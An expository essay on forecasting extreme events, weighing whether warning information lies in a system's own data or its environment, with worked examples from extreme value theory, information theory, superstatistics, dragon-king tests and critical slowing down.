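# Can extreme events be predicted from a system's own data, or only from its environment?

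## What it means to predict an extreme event, and where a system ends

An extreme event is a rare occasion when some quantity goes far beyond its usual range. Floods, earthquakes, stock market crashes and blackouts are the standard examples, and because they can do great harm, researchers in many fields have tried to forecast them. They disagree about which data to use. Some use past measurements of the river, the fault or the market itself, some think the warning signs are in the conditions around it, and some doubt that individual events can be predicted from any data. Part of the disagreement is about the words "extreme", "predict" and "system", which researchers use in different ways.

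### What counts as extreme

Researchers often define extreme events by a threshold. Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Extreme Events*, take a quantity of interest, such as wave height, and count every state in which it exceeds a fixed high value as extreme. This definition is easy to apply, but someone has to choose the threshold. McPhillips, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Extreme Events*, read 244 papers from six disciplines and found that about half never explicitly stated their definition. The statistical thresholds that papers did give were generally between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the most common choices were the 99th percentile and the 100-year event. For daily data, about 36 days a year exceed the 90th percentile and three or four exceed the 99th. Physicists who work with model systems may use much higher thresholds. *Extreme events in a complex network* (2022)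 sets the threshold at six standard deviations above the mean and describes that number as arbitrary.

Whether an event seven standard deviations in size is rare enough to be called extreme depends on the distribution it comes from, as *Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts* (2011) points out. Under a bell curve, values more than six standard deviations above the mean are over a million times rarer than values more than three above it. Under a power law in which frequency falls with the cube of size, doubling the size makes an event only eight times rarer, however large it already was. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. One possible source of heavy tails is hidden conditions that change from one occasion to the next. Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2013), in *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical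 models*, give earthquake energy as an example of a heavy-tailed quantity. The running average of energy per quake jumps with every major one and never settles. Whether the tail is heavy also depends on the variable chosen, since the same quakes have no heavy tail on the magnitude scale, which is logarithmic.

Besides rarity and size, an extreme event can be defined by its harm or its time scale. McPhillips and colleagues found that 23% of the papers they surveyed made harm part of the definition. They object that a city with good flood defenses would then appear to have had no extreme events, so nobody could tell that the defenses had worked. *Extreme events defined* (Broska, Poganietz and Vögele, 2020) takes the opposite side and defines an extreme event as whatever stops a system from functioning normally, because small incidents can have very large effects. Its test case is the European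 blackout of 2006. According to AIP's *Distinguishing extreme events from nominal chaos* (2025), Christophe Letellier and colleagues want a threshold on time scale as well as amplitude, so that ordinary chaotic swings do not count.

An extreme event can be defined as an occasion on which a chosen quantity passes a high threshold that it rarely passes. *Extreme events* (Ghil, Yiou and colleagues, 2011) adopts a narrower working definition from Kantz and others, which requires, among other things, that extreme events be "inherent to the system under study" and not due to external shocks. Under that definition, a flood that follows a cloudburst might not count as an extreme event of the river, which would settle in advance the question of where the warning comes from. The threshold definition is better for asking that question because it leaves the cause open.

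### How often, and when

"Predicting" such events can mean saying how often the quantity passes the threshold in the long run, or saying that the event is more likely now than usual. People often confuse the two tasks, but success at one implies little about success at the other.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, deals with frequency. The analyst picks a high threshold and keeps only the amounts by which past values exceeded it. If the threshold is high enough, these excesses approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, under which the chance that an excess is larger than y is

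(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the spread and ξ, the shape parameter, sets the tail. *A statistical physics and dynamical systems perspective on geophysical extreme events* (Faranda, Messori and colleagues, 2023) explains that a positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative ξ means a largest possible value exists. For example, suppose a river passes its threshold once a year on average and σ is half a meter. The level it passes once a century is then 1.5 meters above the threshold if ξ is −0.2, 2.3 meters if ξ is zero, and 3.8 meters if ξ is 0.2.

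Engineers use such figures in design. A "100-year flood" has a probability of 1 in 100 in any given year, so a treatment plant built to last 30 years has about a 26% chance of experiencing at least one. The calculation assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities governing the record do not change over time, and climate change puts that in doubt. Even where the assumption holds, the method gives no date for the flood, and its estimate for this year is 1% whether the hills upstream are soaked or dry. Ghil and colleagues remark that prediction had largely been limited to the expected time until an event above a certain size, because so much of the literature relied on such methods.

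A forecast for a particular day has to vary with current conditions. Siegert and colleagues illustrate this with noon temperatures in Hannover from 1946 to 2010, after subtracting the normal value for the time of year. In the fitted model, each day's departure from normal is 0.72 times the previous day's, plus a random part with a standard deviation of 3.06 degrees. With a threshold of 8.8 degrees above normal, or two standard deviations of the departures, a day below the threshold has about a 1.5% chance of being followed by a day above it. A forecaster who knows only this frequency will say 1.5% every time. One who also knows today's temperature will say 0.2% after an average day and about 16% after a day 8 degrees above normal, which is about ten times the usual risk, although the event is still unlikely.

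### Hits and false alarms

A precursor is a measurable change that tends to come before an extreme event. Today's high temperature is a simple example. Hallerberg and Kantz (2008), in *When are Extreme Events the better predictable, the larger they are?*, define a precursor as a pattern that typically precedes the event, so an event can also occur without one. Their forecaster compares the latest measurements with the pattern and raises an alarm when the match is close enough.

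The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster announced, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet occasions on which the forecaster announced an event. A looser standard for a match raises both. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate for every standard gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the corner where the forecaster never gives an alarm to the corner where the forecaster always gives one. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners, and a useful forecast lies above it.

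It is better to choose a precursor by asking which conditions are most likely to lead to an event than by the more natural method of collecting past events and looking at what came before them. *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems* (2014) compares the two methods, and the natural one always has the lower ROC curve. For example, clouds come before nearly every flood, but they are a poor precursor because almost no cloudy day leads to a flood.

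The biggest difficulty is that extreme events are rare. Suppose an event happens on one day in a thousand, and a forecaster has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of only 5%. In 100,000 days, the forecaster catches 90 of the 100 events but also raises false alarms on 5% of the 99,900 quiet days. That is 4,995 false alarms, or about 55 for every hit, so 98% of the alarms are wrong. The ROC curve doesn't show this, because its hit rate is calculated only over event days and its false-alarm rate only over quiet days. *Performance Evaluation of the WeatherEx Forecasting System* (2026), a study of monsoon rain in Kerala, therefore separately reports the share of alarms that turned out wrong, called the false-alarm *ratio*.

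Real forecasts do better than that, though not always by much. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017) examined 16 years of forecasts from a Japanese warning center and found that between 55 and 75% of the alarms for the largest class of flare were false. *Clustering-based Identification of Precursors of Extreme Events in Chaotic Systems* (2023) found that over 75% of the precursors it identified in a chaotic flow model led to no extreme event.

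Accuracy is not a useful score for forecasts of rare events, since a forecaster who always says "no" to a one-in-a-thousand event is right 99.9% of the time. The Peirce skill score subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, so always saying "no" scores zero. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) recommends it for rare events because its formula does not include how often they occur. The solar flare study warns that this score and the usual alternatives approach zero for extremely rare events, however skilful the forecast. Both can be true because hit rates tend to fall as events get rarer, and the score falls with them. On an index designed for very rare events, the flare forecasts did beat chance. In Hannover, Siegert and colleagues also found that their judgement of competing forecasts depended partly on the score, so a claim that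 an event is "predictable" means little without the score used to test it.

Anyone who claims that an extreme event can be predicted must also state the lead time, which is the time between the forecast and the event. Even a perfectly accurate flood warning will save few people if it comes only five minutes ahead.

### System and environment

At the Kagetsu gauge, on the Chikugo river system in Japan, for example, the local government set the evacuation warning at a water level of 2.2 meters. *Practical data-driven flood forecasting based on dynamical systems theory* (2020) tested six-hour forecasts there, based on past hourly water levels, on the heavy rains of 2012 and 2017. If the system is the water level at the gauge, its record contains only those hourly levels. The environment is everything else that affects the level, especially rain upstream.

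Hydrologists routinely combine a river's own data with data from its environment in one equation. *Enhancing streamflow forecast and extracting insights using long-short term memory networks* (2019) uses a standard model of this kind for comparison, in which the flow on a given day is a weighted sum of the river's past flows and outside influences, plus noise. How much the outside influences matter depends on the lead time. *Remote Sensing Data Assimilation with a Chained Hydrologic-hydraulic Model for Flood Forecasting* (2024) reran a 2021 flood on the Garonne in France with several assumptions about the water still to arrive from upstream. Forecasts that held the inflow constant from the moment they were made missed the rise of the flood at lead times beyond 12 hours. All versions predicted the peak too late and too low, especially at lead times beyond six hours.

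Whether a flood's cause is internal or external depends on where the forecaster draws the system's boundary. If the rain gauges in the hills count as part of the system, the rainfall figures belong to the system's own data, and a cause that was external becomes internal even though the river hasn't changed. Anyone can win the argument by drawing the boundary wide enough to include every useful variable or narrow enough to exclude them all. A claim about whether the information lies inside or outside the system is therefore empty unless the person making it fixes the boundary first.

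The system's boundary also differs from the boundary of what people measure. A hidden variable, which influences the event but isn't measured, may lie inside or outside the system. Moser, Chen and Andreou (2026), in *Mechanisms and pathways of extreme events in partially observed stochastic dynamical systems*, study extremes that unobserved variables can trigger in observed ones. In one of their examples, satellites observe the sea surface but not the currents below, which most people would count as part of the same ocean.

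### The question in exact form

Let E be the event, X the system's record and Z the environment's record. Information theory measures uncertainty about E by its entropy, H(E), in bits. The mutual information I(E; X) is the amount by which knowledge of X reduces that uncertainty on average. The conditional mutual information I(E; Z | X) is the further reduction that Z brings to someone who already has X. The original uncertainty then splits into parts with nothing left over:

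H(E) = I(E; X) + I(E; Z | X) + H(E | X, Z)

The uncertainty about the event, H(E), equals the amount that the system's record removes, plus the further amount that the environment's record removes, plus the amount that remains when the forecaster has both. The remaining uncertainty limits how accurate any forecast from these data can be. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) call such an upper limit "predictability" in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. For rare events all the terms are small (an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance has an entropy of about 0.011 bits), so their shares of H(E) are more informative than their absolute sizes.

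Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) use the same kind of split in *The Information Theory of Individuality* to ask where an organism ends and its surroundings begin. They call a system informationally closed when the environment adds no information about its future beyond what its present state gives, and they stress that closure does not require causal independence. For example, rain may cause every flood on a river, but I(E; Z | X) will be near zero if the water at the gauge starts to rise early enough to reveal the rain. So even when a shock comes from outside, a forecaster may not need outside data to predict it.

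The order of the terms also matters. Information that X and Z share is counted under X because X comes first, and it would be counted under Z if the order were reversed. Sometimes neither record is useful alone. Suppose two switches control a staircase light, flipping either one changes the light, and each is as likely to be up as down. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, but knowing both is enough to predict it with certainty. The formula counts all of that information under Z, though X is just as necessary. A large I(E; Z | X) therefore shows that the environment's record is needed, but not that it would be enough by itself.

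Once the quantity, threshold, boundary and lead time are fixed, the rival positions differ in how large they take these terms to be. If the information lies in the environment, I(E; X) is small for the largest events, and I(E; Z | X) makes up most of the information available about them in advance. If the system's own record is enough, I(E; X) is large and Z adds almost nothing. If the individual event can't be predicted from any data, H(E | X, Z) stays close to H(E) at any useful lead time, and only the long-run frequency can be forecast.

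## The case that the information lies in the environment

The argument is that a system's largest events almost always require rare conditions set by something outside it. Most of the time outside conditions are ordinary, so the system's everyday fluctuations show only how it behaves under those conditions. A forecaster whose record comes from ordinary times therefore knows little about how the system behaves when a very large event is possible, and can't easily tell when one has become possible.

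Physicists, biologists and complexity researchers have each contributed to this argument. The second step is the best supported, because it follows from the mathematics of mixed probability distributions. Whether the third step holds is a factual question that depends on the system. The fourth is the most open to dispute, because outside conditions may leave traces in the system's own data before the event.

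### Heavy tails from mixed conditions

Let x be the quantity of interest and z the condition outside the system. Then

p(x) = Σ p(x | z) p(z)

where the sum runs over all the conditions. The long-run distribution of x is an average of its distributions under each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Even if x has a thin tail under every single condition, the average can have a heavy one.

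Suppose the daily moves of a price follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 5 on stressed days, and 1% of days are stressed. On a stressed day, a move beyond 10, up or down, is beyond two standard deviations and has a probability of 4.55%. On a calm day, it is beyond ten standard deviations and practically impossible. The overall probability is 1% of 4.55%, or 0.0455%, about one day in 2,200. A single bell curve with the same overall variance would make such moves more than a thousand trillion times rarer.

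The same numbers illustrate the first two steps of the argument. Stressed days produce 13% of the moves beyond 2, 67% of those beyond 3 and practically all of those beyond 5. Someone who studies typical moves is therefore studying mostly calm days, even though the largest moves come from stressed ones.

With only two conditions, the far end of the tail still falls off as steeply as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A power law needs a whole range of conditions, including very rare and very violent ones. Beck and Cohen, in *Superstatistics*, worked out what such a range does. Their basic example is a small particle jostled by a fluid whose temperature varies from place to place and changes slowly. While the particle stays in a region with one temperature, its velocity follows a bell curve, which is wider where the fluid is hotter. Over a long time, the relative weight of a state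 with energy E is

B(E) = ∫ f(β) e^(−βE) dβ

Here β is the inverse of the temperature, so a small β means a hot region, and f(β) describes how often the particle meets each value. At any fixed temperature, the weight falls exponentially with energy. But if β follows a gamma distribution with parameters b and c, the integral equals (1 + bE)^(−c), which is a power law for large E. A gamma distribution arises when β is the sum of the squares of several independent influences that each follow a bell curve, so Beck and Cohen regard it as natural for a fluctuating environment. The resulting curves closely fit measured velocity differences in turbulent flow between rotating cylinders.

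*Asymptotics of superstatistics*, by Touchette and Beck, makes the link between large events and rare conditions exact. For each high energy E, it finds the inverse temperature β that contributes most to B(E), the Boltzmann factor averaged over the distribution f(β). If f(β) is proportional to β^γ near zero, that value is γ/E, and B(E) falls off as E^(−γ−1) whatever the rest of f looks like. States with ten times the energy therefore come mainly from regions ten times as hot. A forecaster who knew only the distribution of ordinary temperatures, even perfectly, could not tell how heavy the tail is. If f(β) instead falls off as e^(−c/β) near zero, B(E) decays roughly exponentially in the square root of E. *Extreme Value Laws for Superstatistics* (2014) uses the same results to study the largest values that such mixtures produce.

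An electricity grid's frequency has to stay close to a fixed value. *Stochastic Modeling of Power-Grid Frequency Fluctuations in Low-Inertia Systems* (2026) models this frequency for Great Britain's grid. With constant parameters, the model had bell-curve tails and underestimated the extremes in the 2020 data. When the parameters varied slowly to represent the grid's changing operating conditions, the simulated frequency had heavy tails like those in the data.

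This way of mixing distributions assumes that conditions change much more slowly than the system responds to them. *High-fidelity inference of power grid frequency distributions* (2026) checked that assumption. In the UK, the time scale on which the imbalance between power supply and demand varied was about 20 times longer than that of the grid's frequency control, though the gap was smaller elsewhere in the data. If the system is the frequency alone, the imbalance is part of its environment.

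### Events of all sizes from outside stress

Models with an outside influence can produce power laws, so a power law alone does not show that large events come from within a system, though many researchers have taken it as a sign that they do. The models can do so without self-organized criticality, a popular explanation in which some slowly driven systems settle by themselves into a state where a small push can start an event of any size.

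Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, studied Zipf's law, a power law in which a system's second most common state occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. They calculated the behavior of 100 units that can each point up or down. The units don't affect one another, but one unobserved variable pushes them all in the same direction. When that variable hardly changed, all states were about equally common. When the variable's standard deviation was ten times larger, Zipf's law appeared, and it remained after a further hundredfold increase.

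They also found that the firing patterns of a motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly watching a moving stimulus came close to Zipf's law. The patterns of a simulated neuron that received the same stimulus did too, though its only internal rule was a brief pause after each spike. An outside variable can therefore produce a pattern that appears to come from internal organization. However, this result is about how often states occur, not how large events are, and it requires a hidden variable that varies widely and many observed variables.

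*Avalanches, Scaling and Coherent Noise* (Newman and Sneppen, 1996) presents the coherent-noise model, a closer match to extreme events. Its many agents, which might be points of contact along a geological fault, never interact. Each can withstand stress up to a threshold between 0 and 1. At every time step, a small fraction of the agents, chosen at random, get new random thresholds. Then a stress of random strength acts on all the agents at once. Every agent whose threshold is below the stress moves and gets a new random threshold, and the number that move is the size of the event.

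Large stresses are rarer than small ones, but their distribution need not have a heavy tail. In the simplest case, the chance of a stress above η is e^(−η/σ), where σ sets the typical strength. Frequent small stresses keep removing agents with low thresholds, so the number of agents rises exponentially with the threshold. A stress stronger by σ is about 2.7 times rarer but moves about 2.7 times as many agents. The chance of an event larger than s is therefore proportional to 1/s, and the density of event sizes falls off as s^(−2). Earthquakes also have an exponent of about 2. Newman and Sneppen suggest that distant tremors or movements deep in the Earth might supply the common stress. They accept that neighboring parts of a fault interact, and argue only that the power law doesn't require this interaction.

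The result is fairly robust. In *Coherent noise, scale invariance and intermittency in large systems*, Sneppen and Newman tried nine distributions of stress and found power laws with exponents from 1.30 to 2.22. They found no power law when stresses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no tail of rare strong ones, or when the distribution of new thresholds fell off faster than the distribution of stresses. In their approximate analysis, every event above a given size comes from a stress above a given level, so the largest events in this model need rare outside conditions.

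The model produces no foreshocks, so the record gives no special warning of the first large event. That event leaves many agents with new, lower thresholds, so even a moderate stress can then move a lot of them. Aftershocks follow at a rate that declines roughly as one over the time since the first event. The record therefore helps predict aftershocks, because they depend on the internal state that the first event left behind.

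Each stress in the model is drawn independently of earlier ones and acts immediately, so outside data would help only if someone could measure the stress before it acted. Otherwise, the first large event could not be predicted from any data, even though its cause was entirely external.

### What a heavy tail does not prove

These models establish that outside conditions can produce heavy tails, but internal processes can do so too. Biswas, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe*, studied a model based on the growth of bacterial cells under constant conditions. A cell's size at birth in one generation determines the next through

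a(next) = s × (αa + β)

where α and β are constants and s is a random factor with an average of 1. In their main example s always lies between 0.5 and 2. If α is below 0.5, the sizes stay within fixed limits. If α is between 0.5 and about 1.03, they have a power-law tail, because a run of large factors multiplies up. Nothing in the surroundings has to change, and the random factor itself has no heavy tail.

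Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, warns against inferring self-organization from a power law, since many other mechanisms produce one. The warning applies equally to inferring an outside cause. Even a good fit to a mixture doesn't show where the changing condition lies. According to *Superstatistics, thermodynamics, and fluctuations* (2007), the varying quantity may be an environmental parameter, but it may also be the volatility of a market or a local variance calculated from the signal itself. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the data to collect are different.

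### How suddenly conditions change

The fourth step of the argument depends on timing, which the example of calm and stress can make precise. Suppose first that each day has a 1% chance of stress, independent of all other days. Past moves may reveal that yesterday was stressed, but that doesn't change the chance of stress tomorrow. A long record can show how often moves beyond 10 occur, but not when the next one will come, and the best forecast remains a 0.0455% chance every day.

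Now suppose that stressed days still make up 1% of all days but come in spells that last 20 days on average. A move of exactly 5 is about 33,000 times more likely on a stressed day than on a calm one, so one such move raises the forecaster's probability of stress from the usual 1% to 99.7%. The spell has a 95% chance of lasting another day, so the chance of a move beyond 10 tomorrow is about 4.3%, or 95 times the long-run figure. If the forecaster was already sure that the previous day was calm, the probability of stress starts below 1% and rises to only 94%, but the forecast is still about 4.1%.

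A forecaster can't use the record to predict a large move on the first day of a stressed spell. First days make up one in 20 stressed days when spells last 20 days on average, and one in two when they last two days. The claim that the information lies in the environment is therefore stronger where conditions change abruptly than where they change slowly. This creates a tension within the case for the environment, because superstatistics requires slowly changing conditions, which a forecaster has the most time to detect from the record.

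By the entropy formula, a forecaster who learns each evening from outside data whether the next day will be stressed removes about 53% of the uncertainty about a move beyond 10. If stress is independent from day to day, the record removes none of that uncertainty, and the entire 53% comes from the outside data. If stress comes in 20-day spells, a forecaster who could read today's conditions perfectly from the record would remove 48%, and outside data would add only about 5 percentage points. In both cases 47% of the uncertainty remains, because most stressed days pass without a move beyond 10.

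Slow change creates a different problem for a forecaster with a short record. With 20-day spells, the calm periods between them average 1,980 trading days, or about eight years. A five-year record that begins in calm has a 53% chance of containing no stressed days. A forecaster using such a record would estimate a standard deviation of 1 and conclude that a move beyond 10 will never happen. Only someone who already knows that stress exists and what it does can make the 4.3% forecast. Xu and colleagues raise the related concern that long-term average measures of stability, and AI methods that learn from large samples, may fail for extreme events.

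A hidden condition can also change before the observed data clearly show it. Moser and colleagues simulated a quantity that grows in bursts whenever a hidden damping variable passes a certain level. When a burst began, the hidden variable had already passed that level, but the observed quantity often showed only weak or ambiguous changes. They conclude that the observed signal alone may not be enough to predict the bursts.

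Their example is better evidence that hidden variables matter than that the environment does. The damping and the observed quantity affect each other, so it would be natural to count both as parts of one system. Another of their models adds a random forcing that the observed quantity doesn't influence, which is closer to an outside condition. In that model, some extremes arose mainly from weakened damping and others mainly from the forcing, even when they were similar in size. Measuring the forcing would therefore have helped with some events but not others.

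### Casti's context and trigger

The complexity researcher John Casti applies a version of the argument to wars, financial crises and the collapse of societies. *Can Earth's and Society's Systems Meet the Needs of 10 Billion People?* (National Research Council, 2014) summarizes a talk in which Casti divided the causes of an extreme event into a context and a random trigger. The context is the range of events possible at a given moment, and the trigger determines which one happens. His examples of triggers are the collapse of Lehman Brothers before the financial crisis and the self-immolation of a Tunisian fruit seller before the Arab Spring. Casti thinks that triggers have no pattern and are not worth analyzing, but that forecasters can assess the context.

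*Landscape and Extreme Events* (2016), from a book Casti co-wrote, compares the context to a landscape that keeps changing shape under someone deciding where to step next. According to a brief from the Asan Institute (2013), this matters most for society because forecasters can't extrapolate from earlier cases to shocks large enough to throw humanity back to a pre-industrial way of life. There is too little data on such shocks and no believable model of them.

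Casti's distinction between context and trigger fits the example of calm and stress quite well. Stress is the context, which accounts for 53% of the uncertainty about a move beyond 10, and the luck of the day is the trigger, which accounts for the other 47%. Someone who knows that stress is present can say that a large move is far more likely than usual, but not that it will happen.

The context of a whole society is much harder to measure. Casti names two things that shape it. One is a mismatch in complexity, where complexity means the number of independent actions a system can take. Casti draws here on Joseph Tainter's account of civilizations that added a new layer of government for each new problem until they had no resources left for the next one. The other is social mood, a group's shared beliefs about its future, which Casti measures with stock market indices because they reflect many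 people's decisions and have a long history.

As evidence, Casti looked at the market one week before US presidential elections and found 26 cases with a clear trend. The incumbent party kept the presidency in all 19 cases where the trend was positive and lost it in all seven where it was negative. The pattern is striking, but a change of party is not a rare event, and the count leaves out elections with no clear trend. For the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak, Casti also reported a strong correlation between regional foreclosure rates and cases two months later. This covers only one outbreak, and Casti did not try to explain the correlation. Neither example includes a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for extreme events.

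Whether a market index is part of the environment also depends on the event being forecast. The index is part of the environment when forecasting an election, but it is the system's own data when forecasting a stock market crash. Successfully predicting a crash from the index would therefore count against the claim that the information lies in the environment.

The theory is still changing. In the talk, both social mood and the complexity mismatch shape the context. In *Excerpts from the book Confronting Complexity* (2016), social mood shapes the range of possible events, while the mismatch helps the trigger determine which one occurs. Casti told the workshop that he did not yet have a fully developed operational theory and that it offered insights rather than specific results.

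### Is the claim trivial?

The claim that the information lies in the environment can be tested if the forecaster fixes the boundary, the threshold and the lead time beforehand and names the outside variable. If the boundary is drawn after the result is known, a supporter can always place whatever helped with the forecast outside it, and the claim can't be wrong. With these choices fixed, the claim is about I(E; Z | X), what the outside variable adds to the record. This could be close to zero if the variable is irrelevant, if it changes too late to give a warning, or if the record already contains everything useful about it.

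If rare outside conditions cause the largest events in particular, data on those conditions should improve predictions more as the size threshold rises. In the example with independent stress, knowing tomorrow's conditions removes about 7% of the uncertainty about a move beyond 2, compared with 53% for a move beyond 10. If outside data in a real system helped as much with small events as with large ones, that would be evidence against the claim, even if the data were useful.

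Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one series improves a forecast of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. Ordinary transfer entropy mostly reflects typical values, because these make up most of the data. *Causal inference in time series in terms of Rényi transfer entropy* (2022) uses a version with an adjustable parameter, α, that lets the analyst focus on selected parts of the distribution, such as sudden jumps. For bell-curve variables, this version is equivalent to Granger causality, a standard test of whether one series helps to predict another. In a trial on two chaotic systems, one driving the other, the method reliably identified the driver only when the link between them was fairly weak.

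Such tests need many extreme events, and there are few. *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (2026) found in four simple simulated examples that the flow of information can differ between extreme and frequent events, and that estimates are less precise at low values of α, which give more weight to the tails. *Attributing extreme-event probability to a source variable* (2026) reports that one common way of calculating Rényi transfer entropy isn't a proper measure of added information unless α equals 1, and can give a negative result. It describes surrogate tests as essential at low α. The analyst repeats the calculation with artificial versions of the outside series that have no real link to the system, and accepts the original result only if it clearly exceeds the results from the artificial series.

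## The case that the system's own record is enough

If one process produces both a system's everyday fluctuations and its largest events, a forecaster can learn about the largest events by studying that process, and may need no data from outside the system. The physicist Holger Kantz, a leading supporter of this view, argues in *Extreme events in nature* (Kantz, 2006) that the dynamics behind a system's normal fluctuations must also be able to generate its extremes. MPIPKS (2006), a Max Planck institute in Dresden, described the potential for extreme events as "an intrinsic property of complex dynamics" when it announced a workshop that Kantz helped to organize.

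In a system without randomness, the present state fixes the future. If the system comes close to a state that it passed through just before an earlier extreme event, another one will probably follow, so a forecaster can search the record for such states without knowing the system's equations. In a chaotic system, small differences between the two states grow, which limits how far ahead forecasts can reach, and real systems also contain noise. Kantz, Altmann and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamical Interpretation of Extreme Events*, therefore describe such predictions as usually probabilistic. Their example is predicting wind gusts.

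Kantz's claim is partly true by definition, because Kantz's working definition of an extreme event excludes external shocks. Even an event that arises within the system may develop through states that the system never visited during the record, which leaves the forecaster with no past states to compare them with.

### Dragon kings

Many physicists expect the largest events to give no special warning if event sizes follow a power law. They see a great earthquake as a small one that didn't stop, so nothing distinguishes it in advance. Sornette, of ETH Zurich, replies that the very largest events often don't fit the power law. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he calls them dragon kings, extreme events with a mechanism of their own. The mechanism is typically a positive feedback, in which growth causes more growth, and it often carries the system towards a tipping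 point, where its behavior changes abruptly. Sornette argues that this build-up produces useful precursors. *Prediction* (2010) presents the idea as a refutation of the "black swan" view that extreme events strike at random, without precursors.

Material failure is a good example. When engineers put a composite material under constant stress, tiny cracks give off sounds whose energies follow a power law. The final break releases many times more energy than any earlier crack. Since the stress stays the same, the build-up to the break must happen inside the material.

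Sornette's argument about stock markets is less conclusive. Suppose an index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years, yet many crashes of that size have happened in recent decades. Sornette concludes that large losses briefly become dependent on one another and that statistics on single days don't show this. The calculation disproves independence, but the externally caused spells of stress in the earlier example would also make runs of large losses far more common. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette attributes crashes to herding, borrowing and other internal feedbacks, and reports successful market warnings.

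### How to test for one

Every record has a largest event, so being the largest doesn't make an event a dragon king. Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, look at the gaps between the largest values. They take the logarithms of the n largest sizes and rank them from x₁, the largest, down to xₙ. Under a power law, the gaps tend to be wider near the top. Multiplying each gap by its rank removes this effect:

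z_k = k × (x_k − x_(k+1))

If the suspects are the r largest events, the test compares their average scaled gap with that of the rest:

T = [(z₁ + … + z_r) / r] ÷ [(z_(r+1) + … + z_n) / (n − r)]

Under a power law, T is usually near 1, whatever the exponent. With one suspect and 20 other gaps, a power law produces a T above about 2.4 less than 10% of the time, which is the cutoff Pisarenko and Sornette use. They found an exponent of about 1.5 for British cities, so the largest city has to be about five times the size of the second largest to count as a dragon king.

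London passed this test when they compared its gap with at least five others, but not with two, three or four. Another of their tests fits a power law to the other cities and calculates how unlikely the largest one is. It gave London a probability of 9.8%, just under the cutoff. The two tests gave different results for Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and Pisarenko and Sornette acknowledge that a power law doesn't fit the other large Russian cities very well. They found no dragon kings among cities in Germany or the United States.

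These results depend on several choices. In the test that fits a power law, Pisarenko and Sornette picked the suspects and the lower size limit by eye. A 10% cutoff also means that one in ten samples from a pure power law will appear to contain a dragon king. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) explains that two very large events can hide each other from a test, that a very large event can make its ordinary neighbors look anomalous, and that the results can change if the assumed distribution is wrong. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) uses the same approach to look for dragon kings among earthquakes. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, report clear evidence of dragon kings in many systems but call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

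Even a clear result from the test is weak evidence that dragon kings can be predicted. The test identifies a dragon king only after it has happened, and Pisarenko and Sornette accept that strong external forces can cause one. To give a warning, a forecaster has to detect the build-up before the event.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

One possible sign of a build-up is critical slowing down. A system in a stable state returns to it after each small disturbance, and near some kinds of tipping point the return becomes slower. In the simplest model, the distance x from the resting state follows

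dx/dt = −rx + s × noise

Here r is the rate at which the system is pulled back, and s is the strength of the random disturbances. The model has two simple consequences:

variance = s² / (2r)

correlation between values a time t apart = e^(−rt)

If s is 1 and r falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises from 0.5 to 5, and the correlation between values one time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. When r reaches zero, nothing pulls the system back.

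A forecaster can detect both changes by measuring x regularly, without knowing why r is falling. The cause may well be outside the system. An external cause can therefore show up in the system's own record through critical slowing down, provided that it acts slowly.

The correlation is the better guide. Stronger disturbances also raise the variance but don't change the correlation, so a higher variance alone may only reflect stronger disturbances from the environment. Both are hard to estimate from a short record, because each new value adds less information when it is similar to the last. Over 100 time units, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 14% when r is 1 and 45% when r is 0.1.

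### Forecasts in an electronic circuit

Critical slowing down applies to systems that are losing stability. Many extreme events are brief excursions from which the system returns by itself, and predicting these requires a different precursor. Cavalcante, Oriá, Sornette and colleagues found one in a laboratory experiment (*Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system*, 2013).

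One experiment used two nearly identical chaotic circuits, connected so that the first drove the second. The state of each circuit consists of two voltages and a current. The circuits stayed closely in step most of the time, but noise and slight differences between their components occasionally made them diverge briefly before they came back together. The size of an event was the largest difference between the circuits during one of these divergences.

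Events with sizes between 0.04 and 1.8 followed a power law with an exponent of about −2. Above 2.4, there was a separate peak of very large events, which Cavalcante and colleagues identify as dragon kings. Their mechanism is partly shared with the smaller events, however. The peak contains about as many events as the power law would predict if it continued to infinity, which suggests that these events would have followed the power law if something hadn't limited their size.

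The bursts begin when the circuits come near an unstable resting point, where all voltages and currents are zero. Small differences between the circuits grow very quickly there, and a longer, closer approach produces a larger burst. The team therefore used a close approach as the precursor, forecasting a very large event whenever the first circuit's distance from the resting point, which could reach about 4, stayed below 0.5. They chose this threshold by trial to minimize false predictions.

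They then used the forecasts to prevent the events. Whenever the first circuit's distance fell below the threshold, they applied a small correction to the second circuit, equal to about 3% of the system's size. The correction was on 1.5% of the time, and the largest events disappeared, while small and medium ones continued as before. The main text gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate, but the result implies a high hit rate, since the correction could only stop events that had been forecast.

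The forecast used the system's own data if the system is the pair of circuits, but outside data if the system is only the second circuit. Even in that case, the second circuit's own record should contain the same warning, because the two circuits are synchronized before each event.

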